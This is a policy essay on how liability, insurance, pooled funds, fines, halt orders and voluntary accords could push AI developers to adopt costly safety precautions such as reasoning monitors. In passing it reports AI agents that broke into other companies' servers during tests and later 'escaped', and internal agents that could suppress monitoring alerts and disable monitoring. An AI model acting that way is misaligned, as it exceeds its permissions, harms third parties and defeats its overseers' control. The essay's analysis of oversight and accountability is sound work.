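Insurance that covers a whole loss can remove a firm's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a firm has a 2% yearly chance of a $5bn accident and can halve that chance by spending $30m a year. Without insurance, the firm spends the $30m because it expects to save $50m a year in losses. If it has full cover and its premium doesn't depend on its precautions, the spending saves it nothing, so it stops. A deductible, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself, could restore the incentive, but here it would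 have to be at least $3bn.

A legislator could avoid relying on what insurers can see by requiring the developer to hold $30bn in assets of its own. Nobody would then have to inspect the developer's precautions, because it would have enough to lose to take care without supervision. But few startups have $30bn, and the assets must still be worth that much after the accident. Trout reports that economic theory doesn't settle which requirement is better. Requiring assets may work better if the firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and requiring insurance may work better if it mainly controls how severe the accident is.

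The law can also let firms choose how to show that they could pay. American owners of underground fuel tanks have to show that they could pay for a leak, and they can use proof such as insurance, a guarantee, a letter of credit, a trust fund or a surety bond (EPA, 2014). A surety bond is a promise by another company, usually an insurer, to pay if the owner doesn't.

### The market in late 2026

Nobody sells $10bn of AI cover. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars' worth of cover and could afford it, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, a large company that mainly insures other insurers, offers cover of up to $50m for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens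 of billions of dollars or more, though these insurers have an interest in making the risk look large.

Most existing AI cover is "silent", meaning that it comes from policies that neither name AI losses nor exclude them. The insurance broker Aon puts the silent share at more than 90%. The main policies are cyber insurance, general liability insurance (for injuries and property damage), and errors and omissions insurance (for faulty professional or technical services).

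Suppose a bank's AI agent breaks into another company's servers while doing a routine task. The bank claims on its cyber policy, but the insurer says it meant to cover only attacks on the bank. Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so the insurer may well have to pay. But the insurer never priced the risk or asked how the bank controlled its agents. Silent coverage therefore protects the bank without putting any pressure on it to be careful.

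In 2026, Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers including AIG and Chubb can now use them, and Verisk is considering more exclusions for AI agents.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes excluding AI risks from cover. In a letter to leading insurers, its head of broking, Nick Studer, called such exclusions a "backward step" that would create more uncertainty and disputes, Hindustan Times reports. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes one. Its opposition is unsurprising because it acts for the companies that buy insurance, but Studer does concede in the letter that agents create new kinds of risk.

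Excluding AI losses from an insurance policy can be good or bad for safety, depending on the customer's wealth. A bank with $5bn that loses its cover for a $20m accident has more reason to control its agents. A firm with $1m can lose at most $1m from the same accident, and its victims now have no insurer to claim from. Instead of excluding AI losses, insurers should replace silent coverage, where a policy neither names nor excludes these losses, with cover that names them and is priced for them. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurance regulators encourage or order insurers to end silent AI coverage by a set date.

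Insurers also worry about correlated losses. According to the same paper, more than 80% of AI deployments depend on models from three companies. Suppose an insurer sells $10m of cover to each of 1,000 deployers. If each has a 1% chance of a full claim each year, the insurer expects to pay about $100m a year. But if 400 of them use the same model and a fault in it harms all their customers at once, leading to 400 full claims, the insurer owes $4bn. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. This is prudent, but it means the policies don't cover the losses that model developers are best placed to prevent.

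Observers disagree about where the AI insurance market is heading. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on safety standards. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6bn business in the United States. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more pessimistic, citing an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the nine standard tests of insurability and struggled with five more. CSIS considers the worst problem to be that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist.

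The insurance market could grow as the optimists expect without bringing the safety gains they also expect. In the example, the $10bn policy did not improve safety when the insurer couldn't see the precaution.

### How insurers raise care, and when moral hazard wins

Trout has developed the fullest account of when insurance reduces harm. His employer sells AI insurance and would profit if legislators took his advice. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says that he finished the research before he joined the company and that it didn't pay for the work.

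His framework has two steps. The first is to ask whether firms already take too little care, for example because they can't pay for a disaster or don't believe one will happen. If they already take the right amount, insurance can only make them less careful. If they take too little, the second step is to ask whether the insurer will do enough to outweigh moral hazard.

The main ways insurers can make customers more careful are to charge less for safer practices, require particular safeguards, inspect customers, and refuse to insure them. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to the findings. Monitoring can also work on individuals. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

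An insurer could treat an AI developer in the same way. It could offer a discount for reasoning monitors, require them on every test that gives an agent internet access, and ask for logs to check that staff had switched them on. Refusing to insure a developer only puts pressure on it if cover is compulsory, because otherwise it can go without.

Insurers can also refuse to pay a claim if the insured firm broke the policy's terms. That punishes the firm but leaves the victims with nothing. A compulsory scheme should therefore make the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the firm.

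An insurer works harder to reduce risk when it could lose more. With $10bn of cover, it would save $50m a year by getting the developer to install the precaution, so it could easily justify spending $5m on inspections. With a $50m policy, it would save only $250,000 a year and would probably just send a questionnaire. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above roughly $100m than to smaller ones.

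Insurers usually fail to prevent moral hazard when they have thousands of small customers, because checking each one would cost more than it saved. They also usually fail when claims arrive decades after the carelessness, as with asbestos, because premiums then rise too late to change anyone's conduct. A fund that charges everyone the same rate does even less to prevent moral hazard. For example, America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, which an oil company can't reduce by being careful.

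Research on pollution insurance broadly fits this account. Trout finds that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful and at best helped a little, while cover for large accidents such as oil spills appears to have reduced such accidents.

Misuse is harder to insure than harmful autonomous behaviour. The criminal who wrote the computer worm couldn't insure himself against the consequences. The developer of the model he used could insure its own liability for weak safeguards, but last year's attacks may not help the insurer predict next year's. For harmful autonomous behaviour, the insurer can at least pay experts to test the agent. Trout points out that this is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to see how it fails. However, the breach of Hugging Face began during a test, so the testers would need insurance too.

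Trout uses this framework to compare two kinds of compulsory insurance. The worse kind applies to many firms, requires only about $100m of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Large companies could meet the requirement through a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent), so they would be monitoring their own risks.

The better kind of insurance requirement applies only to the few leading developers and only to catastrophes. It requires at least $2bn of cover from an independent insurer with a strong credit rating. Trout expects this to make the insurer study the risk closely before an accident, because waiting to learn from claims would be too risky.

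However, $2bn of cover is too little to change the decision in the $150m example if the insurer charges only what it expects to pay. The premium would fall by $10m, so the developer would save $110m in total. The result may differ if the insurer charges extra for uncertainty. Insurers told Trout they might want 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At 6%, the $2bn policy would cost $120m a year. If the insurer halved that premium in return for the precaution, the developer would save $160m in total and buy the precaution.

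Legislators shouldn't rely on insurers to offer such a generous discount. It would be safer for the policy to require named safeguards, because the developer then couldn't operate without them, whatever the discount.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

The US government has hoped before that insurance would make a technology safer. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers.

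The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little to make computer systems more secure. They expect the same of AI insurance, for several reasons.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies had to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

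Insurers also struggled to judge how well a customer protected itself. Most relied on long questionnaires, which can miss important weaknesses. For example, a company may truthfully say that it asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in, but have forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Thorough inspections might have annoyed customers and sent them to a competitor. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

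The breach of Hugging Face shows how a questionnaire could fail for AI. If an insurer had asked OpenAI in June 2026 whether it monitored its models' reasoning, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it did for many training runs and most internal coding work, even though it did not monitor reasoning in the tests that went wrong.

Lawyers made the problem worse. Insurers often supply lawyers to manage the response to an attack, and some of those lawyers didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims sued. This helped the customer avoid liability but stopped the insurer from learning which safeguards worked. If an AI insurer's first step after an accident is to send in lawyers and keep the investigators' findings from the customer's own engineers, it is probably doing more to reduce claims than to prevent accidents.

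Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved recently. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form, and insurers largely agree on a few safeguards every customer should have. He accepts the criticism of the lawyers and thinks the remedy is clearer liability and a requirement that firms disclose incidents. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so firms gain less by hiding evidence of it.

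He replies that even crude premiums do some good. If a premium rises with a company's size, the company has a reason to run fewer risky systems, even though it earns no discount for making each one safer. This is true in principle, but the effect may be small. Suppose the developer with $20bn runs the earlier service, which earns $300m a year and carries a 0.5% yearly chance of the accident. The developer expects to lose $100m of its own money each year. Buying $10bn of cover at a price equal to the expected payout would cost another $50m a year, so the developer would still make $150m and keep the service going. If the insurer charged 6% of the limit, the cover would cost $600m and the developer would drop the service. But a developer with a much safer service would face the same price if the insurer couldn't tell the two apart.

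Trout also argues that insurers can price a risk before they have much data on it. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. This is only one example, though an impressive one, and reactor designs change much more slowly than AI models do.

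Schwarcz and Wolff are more convincing about ordinary AI insurance for the thousands of firms that deploy agents. These firms resemble the customers of cyber insurers, and insurers competing for their business will tend to send them questionnaires. Trout is more convincing about a few large developers, because an insurer with billions at stake can afford to station engineers on site. But nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a strict federal regulator, so their record doesn't show that insurance could replace one.

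A regulator can check which account fits an insurer by asking it to quote for the same developer with and without a particular safeguard. If both quotes have the same price and conditions, the insurer gives the developer no reason to adopt that safeguard.

### Evidence from fuel tanks and oil wells

Underground fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce accidents. Tanks at petrol stations can leak into drinking water, and many of their owners are too small to pay for the clean-up. Under federal rules from 1988, owners had to buy at least $1m of cover per leak or join a state fund that provided similar protection, according to Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*

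*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) followed individual sites over 14 years and compared leaks under state funds with leaks under private insurance. This was possible because states made different choices between the two and changed them over time. Replacing a state fund with private insurance cut the number of costly leaks by more than 20%. In one state, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400m in clean-up costs and environmental damage. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak.

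This comparison is between cover priced according to risk and cover that is not, so it is strong evidence for risk-based pricing and a reason for legislators to be wary of paying for AI accidents from a flat-rate public fund. It doesn't show how tank owners would have behaved with no cover at all.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) looked at whether insurance also works better than fines and safety rules. Fines after a leak have little effect on small firms that can go bankrupt, and firms may ignore rules about how to manage their tanks. According to R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*, the study compared states such as Michigan, which made private insurance compulsory, with others such as Indiana and Illinois, which relied on the state for inspection and clean-up. The study concluded that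 insurance can produce the right level of care even where fines and rules don't. One likely advantage is that an official can check an insurance certificate in minutes but has to visit a firm to check how it looks after its tanks.

AI developers are much harder to insure. An insurer can find out a tank's age and material and learn from thousands of similar tanks. The leaks in the 2009 study also cost roughly $130,000 each, going by its totals, which is far less than a $100bn accident.

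A second test comes from Texas, where a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to obtain insurance or a bond for environmental damage they might not be able to pay for. Insurers base the price on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare what happened to small and large firms when the requirement took effect.

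The small firms did substantially less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive drilling stopped, but its total cost, including environmental damage, may have exceeded its value. Strict liability alone seemed to have the opposite effect with toxic waste.

The same rule for AI would probably drive some small developers out of the market. That would be worthwhile if the larger developers were safer, as larger firms were in Texas, but it would also leave even more customers dependent on the same few models. An insurer worried about losses hitting many customers at once might therefore prefer a market with more developers.

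The Texas bonds also show the risk of setting the required amount too low. The amount depends on how many wells a company has, according to Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. A company with 100 or more wells had to post $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well. After 31 Texas companies filed for bankruptcy in a single year, critics warned that taxpayers would have to pay to plug abandoned wells. Legislators should base any bond for AI developers on the worst credible claim and raise it as the developers' systems become more capable.

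### Paying for the largest losses

The table applies the main proposals to the $20bn developer, which will buy the precaution only if doing so saves at least $150m a year. The table assumes that insurers can see the precaution and charge premiums equal to the claims they expect to pay.

| Remedy | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover of $2bn | $110m | Too small to change the decision through price alone |
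| Compulsory cover of $10bn | $150m | No insurer sells it |
| Developers' mutual with $10bn | $150m | Slow to build up the money |
| Pool like the one for nuclear plants | $102.5m | Most of the money comes from other firms at a flat rate |
| Shared residual liability | $100m, plus pressure from rivals | Rivals may be unable to check on the developer or to pay |
| Free government backstop | $100m at most | Taxpayers carry the risk |
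| Punitive damages in smaller cases | About $110m | Courts limit the awards |

**Compulsory cover** fails if nobody will sell it. A law that demanded $10bn of cover now would in effect ban every developer that needed it. Trout expects supply to become a problem above about $500m. If it does, he would make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators set up when the ordinary market won't provide cover. A legislator could start with an amount insurers already sell, require safeguards as a condition, and raise the amount on a published timetable.

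**A mutual** is an insurer owned by its policyholders. In an AI mutual, the leading developers would pay premiums into a common fund and could lend the insurer engineers who understand the technology. Each member would want the others to be careful, because it would share their losses. Trout thinks mutuals have the best record of reducing accidents. The owners of American nuclear plants formed one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only plants that belong to the industry's inspection body and uses the inspectors' findings to set premiums.

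That mutual covers damage to the owners' own plants and the cost of replacing their lost electricity. Plant owners already had good reasons to prevent both, so its success is weaker evidence of how well a mutual would work for harm to strangers. Five developers each paying in $100m a year would take 20 years to build a $10bn fund, even with no claims. A new mutual would therefore have to borrow, buy insurance of its own or ask its members for a large sum at the start. It would also need rules to stop established developers from using membership to keep out new ones. If it never charges a member more or threatens to expel one, it probably isn't controlling its members' risks.

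**The American nuclear liability pool** has two layers. Under the Price–Anderson Act, the operator of each nuclear site has had to carry $500m of private insurance since January 2024. If an accident costs more than that, all operators share the excess, each owing up to about $158m for every reactor it runs. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15bn, so victims could collect nearly $16bn in all. The law then caps the industry's liability, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

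This spreads a large bill very widely. The AI industry couldn't do the same because it has so few leading developers. Five of them would owe $3bn each to raise the same $15bn. The pool also does little for safety by itself. If a precaution at another reactor cut the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, it would save the owner of a single reactor less than $800,000 a year on average, which is hardly enough to pay for monitoring the other reactor.

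**Shared residual liability** is Friedman's proposal to make rivals pay whatever the responsible firm can't. He would divide the bill according to how risky each rival is, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. In most cases, the responsible firm would have to spend everything it had before the others paid. He also considers having rivals pay sooner, for instance to save a firm close to a safety breakthrough, and suggests making the responsible firm repay them over time.

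In the $150m example, the developer's four rivals would have to pay the missing $80bn, or $20bn each. The precaution would save each of them $100m a year. The developer would lose only $50m by buying it, so any one of the rivals would gain by covering that loss. Friedman expects this shared interest to lead to safety agreements, outside audits and perhaps a mutual.

The nuclear industry's experience is discouraging. Congress made plant owners share the cost of large accidents in 1975, but Trout notes that they did not police one another effectively until the Three Mile Island accident forced them to. The sums at stake were much smaller then, so this evidence isn't conclusive. A bigger worry is that AI developers may not let a rival inspect their tests, because they guard their secrets closely. If the rivals had only $20bn each, the accident could also bankrupt the whole industry. The measures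 Friedman suggests depend mostly on a firm's size, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by installing better monitors.

**A government backstop**, which some people in the industry have called for, would pay for losses above what insurers can bear. It would help keep insurance available after a disaster. As Trout describes, insurers lost $32.5bn in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then largely stopped covering terrorism, which held up building projects because lenders required that cover.

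A free government backstop gives developers no reason to be more careful, and it makes them less careful if it also rescues their owners. The government could charge for it instead. Suppose it covered the $70bn of damages left after the developer's own $20bn and a $10bn insurance policy. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $700m a year without the precaution and $350m with it. The $350m saved on the fee would bring the developer's total gain from the precaution to $500m a year, which is what the precaution is worth to society. This is the only remedy here that gives the developer the full incentive, but officials would have to estimate the risk and resist pressure to lower the fee. They would also have to raise the fee when a developer drops a major safeguard, because otherwise the backstop would become a subsidy.

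Weil proposes **punitive damages**, which go beyond compensating the victim, to deal with accidents that no firm could pay for. Courts would award them in smaller cases where the same carelessness could have caused a catastrophe. The firm would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

Suppose the precaution also halves a 10% yearly chance of a $20m accident. This saves the developer only $1m a year in expected compensation. To make up the rest of the $50m shortfall, a court would have to add $980m in punitive damages, or 49 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation are likely to be constitutional, and at that ratio the punitive damages would add $9m a year to the incentive. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, so Weil's approach would need a change in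 the law. Large awards for small accidents would also give firms a strong reason to hide those accidents.

A legislator who had to choose today could require leading developers to buy as much independent cover as the market offers, with inspections and named safeguards as conditions of that cover. The legislator could also charge them for a public backstop above that amount. The private cover would be far too small for its price alone to persuade the $20bn developer to pay for the precaution, so most of the incentive would have to come from the conditions and the backstop fee.

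## Set duties and fines that apply before harm occurs

A legislator can also require a precaution directly instead of relying on making the firm pay after an accident. Under strict liability, the hypothetical developer with $20bn turned down the $150m precaution because it couldn't lose more than it had. If the law requires the precaution, an inspector who finds it missing can fine the developer while the developer still has money.

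### When rules do better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: whether officials or firms know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for all the harm, whether firms might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

The second and third factors favour rules for the most powerful AI systems. No developer could pay for a loss the size of the coronavirus pandemic, and many couldn't pay for a much smaller one. Developers may also escape lawsuits because the cause of the harm is hard to trace. For example, the victims of the computer worm may never learn which model the criminal used. But an inspector can see that a developer has switched off its monitors, and doesn't need to trace anyone's loss to that decision.

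Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts are needed only after an accident, while a regulator has to check careful firms as well as careless ones. But these running costs are small compared with the possible harm. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing office, $300m over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If spending $100m a year led just one developer like the one in the example to buy the precaution, society would still be $250m a year better off.

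### What regulators don't know

Differences in knowledge usually favour liability, because a firm knows its own systems better than an official does. In Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, regulation fails to achieve the right level of care because regulators lack this information, and liability fails to achieve it because firms may go bankrupt or may not be sued.

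Suppose a regulator requires every developer to buy the $150m precaution. Society gains $350m a year when the developer whose accident would cost $100bn buys it. But if another developer's weaker models could do at most $20bn of damage, the precaution prevents only $100m of expected harm, so $50m is wasted. Seven such developers would cancel out the gain from the first. If each of the seven had $20bn to pay damages, liability alone would have led them to make the right choice and not buy the precaution.

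Which firms a rule covers therefore matters a great deal. Legislators mostly set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model and for the developer's revenue, since officials can check both, but neither measures danger directly. A small firm that finds a way to train with less computing power could build a model with strong hacking skills and still fall below both thresholds.

Rules can also go out of date. After July, a regulator might reasonably have required every developer to use reasoning monitors during tests. According to Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer could have followed the regulator's rule and still had monitors that its agents could switch off.

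A rule can require a result, such as keeping test agents off other people's computers, and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Such a rule stays current longer than a list of required methods, but compliance is harder to check before something goes wrong. Alternatively, a regulator could update the list each year, but this works only if the regulator employs people who understand the latest models.

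Shavell concludes that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. A rule can set a minimum for every covered developer, and liability can encourage those with unusually dangerous systems to do more. In the earlier example of the developer with $100bn, an inspector would probably never notice whether it had done the extra $40m of careful engineering, but strict liability gave it a reason to do that work.

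### The European, Californian and New York laws

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the strictest cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

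A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, evaluate its models throughout their development and use, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

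The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach (European Commission, *Article 101*). A developer risks the same fine for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

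The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins during their tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

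*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. If courts accept that reading, the duty to take care would begin only after the escape, when it is too late for the most useful precautions. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

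California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500m in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing each new model, a report on it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

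That last duty could cover a research model that never goes on sale, but the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, in one incident. The framework therefore does not require a developer to guard against smaller harms, such as a break-in that would cost its victim $5m.

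The largest fine is $1m per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum from $10m and to require only large developers to have a framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which turns a published promise into a legal duty. But the law largely lets the developer decide what to promise, so a developer whose framework never mentions reasoning monitors doesn't break it by not using them. Regulators can spot this problem by checking whether firm commitments in one year's framework become vague intentions in the next.

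OpenAI has asked California to go further and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could lead them to break into other people's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This rule would cover the tests that went wrong in July. It would also benefit OpenAI, because its rivals would have to pay for monitoring that OpenAI has already promised to do.

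New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its final form, it closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and a similar duty to publish a safety framework. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced maximum fines of $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

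| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Those above 10^26 operations and $500m of revenue | Those above 10^26 operations and $500m of revenue |
| Main procedures | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Published framework, risk reports, incident reports | Published framework, risk reports, incident reports |
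| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| Action by December 2026 | Requests for information; formal proceedings planned | No fine publicly known | None, because the law is not yet in force |
| Gap for deployers | These duties bind developers; separate duties cover only some deployers | No duties for firms that only deploy a model | No duties for firms that only deploy a model |

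The gap for deployers is large. Neither American law would stop the bank from giving its customer-service agent permission to change every record. The EU has separate duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it has postponed most of them until December 2027 or later. Even then, many ordinary office agents won't count as high-risk.

A law can cover deployers as well as sellers, as the EU's new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent does. Since 2 December 2026, using or selling such a system has carried fines of up to €35m or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators could start by requiring deployers of AI agents to limit each agent's permissions to what its task needs, keep logs and name someone who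 can switch it off. Most firms could afford these duties. In the earlier accountancy example, narrower permissions prevented more harm than they cost.

### The $150m precaution with a fine

The precaution costs $150m a year but saves the developer with $20bn only $100m. A fine for leaving out the precaution can make up the $50m difference if it is large enough and likely enough to be imposed.

Suppose the developer also has $20bn of annual turnover, so a 3% fine would be $600m. The developer will buy the precaution if it thinks the regulator has at least a one-in-twelve chance of catching and fining it in a given year, because a twelfth of $600m is $50m.

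A $1m fine is never enough incentive, because a developer certain to pay it would still save $49m a year by skipping the precaution. The table shows the same comparison for other penalties, assuming that skipping the precaution breaks the law and counts as one violation.

| Penalty | Largest cost in a year | Chance of a fine needed to supply $50m |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 3% of turnover | $600m | 1 in 12 |
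| June 2026 federal draft: $1m per violation per day | $365m | About 1 in 7 |
| California's original bill: $10m | $10m | Never enough |
| New York: $3m for a later violation | $3m | Never enough |
| California: $1m | $1m | Never enough |

A court could count several violations, but California would need 50 a year for its fines to total $50m. The state's fine could still persuade a developer to publish a report that costs $200,000 to write, but it is much too small to persuade one to pay for expensive confinement and monitoring.

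A regulator could easily fall short of a one-in-twelve chance. Suppose it inspects a quarter of developers each year, notices the missing precaution half the time and imposes a fine in half of those cases. The overall chance of a fine is then one in sixteen. Inspecting every developer each year would raise it to one in four, which is more than enough.

The maximum fine is also a poor guide to what firms expect to pay. If the Commission usually charged a tenth of the maximum, the developer would expect any fine to be $60m and would buy the precaution only if the chance of being fined were at least five in six. Fines based on turnover also give startups with few sales little incentive to take precautions. For a firm with turnover below about $1.7bn, a 3% fine would be less than the precaution's $50m cost, even if the fine were certain.

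If the regulator acts only after the $100bn accident, the fine adds no incentive because the developer has already lost everything. The incentive comes from inspections and fines in years without an accident. A legislator can judge whether a regulator is providing it by counting how many developers it inspected in the past year and how many breaches it found before anyone was harmed.

### Orders to stop or withdraw a model

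Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. Unlike a fine, a restriction or withdrawal reduces or stops what the developer earns from the model in the EU until it corrects the problem.

If an order to halt for one month would cost the hypothetical developer $500m in lost profit, a one-in-ten chance of receiving one would be enough to make it buy the precaution. An order also reduces the danger immediately, whereas a developer can pay a fine and carry on, which is bad when the next accident could bankrupt it.

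Officials can also halt a model when they shouldn't. Without the precaution, the developer causes an average of $1bn of harm a year, or about $83m a month, so a month's halt that costs $500m isn't worthwhile at that level of risk. It becomes worthwhile if a warning suggests that the danger has risen at least sixfold, or if a much shorter halt would be long enough to install the precaution. Halts should also be short because customers lose a useful service. The power to halt a model should therefore come with a quick appeal and a clear statement of what the developer must do to restart.

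Legislators who want to prevent another July incident need a power to stop training and testing as well as sales. Withdrawing a model from sale would not have affected OpenAI's research model, which wasn't on sale, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court for something similar, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to let the government halt the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk. A specific power to do this would be quicker to use than a lawsuit, because officials would not first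 have to persuade a judge that an old law applies to a new danger.

### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for correcting faults. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord adds no legal requirements.

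The accord's scope is fairly good. The companies promised to monitor models during training as well as after release, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. These promises fit the July incident better than the Commission official's reading of the AI Act does. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work.

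The administration argues that rules would slow American companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in March 2026 that a patchwork of 50 state regimes would "stifle innovation" and threaten America's lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). After the signing, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

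This argument has some merit, because companies know more than officials about their own systems and can change a safeguard in days. OpenAI tightened its test systems after July without waiting for a new law. The accord also leaves room to make some of its terms binding later, so it could help legislators learn which procedures are practical.

Senators from both parties were dissatisfied with the accord. Trump had called it "morally binding", but Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could stop being morally bound. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that voluntary measures wouldn't protect critical infrastructure. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

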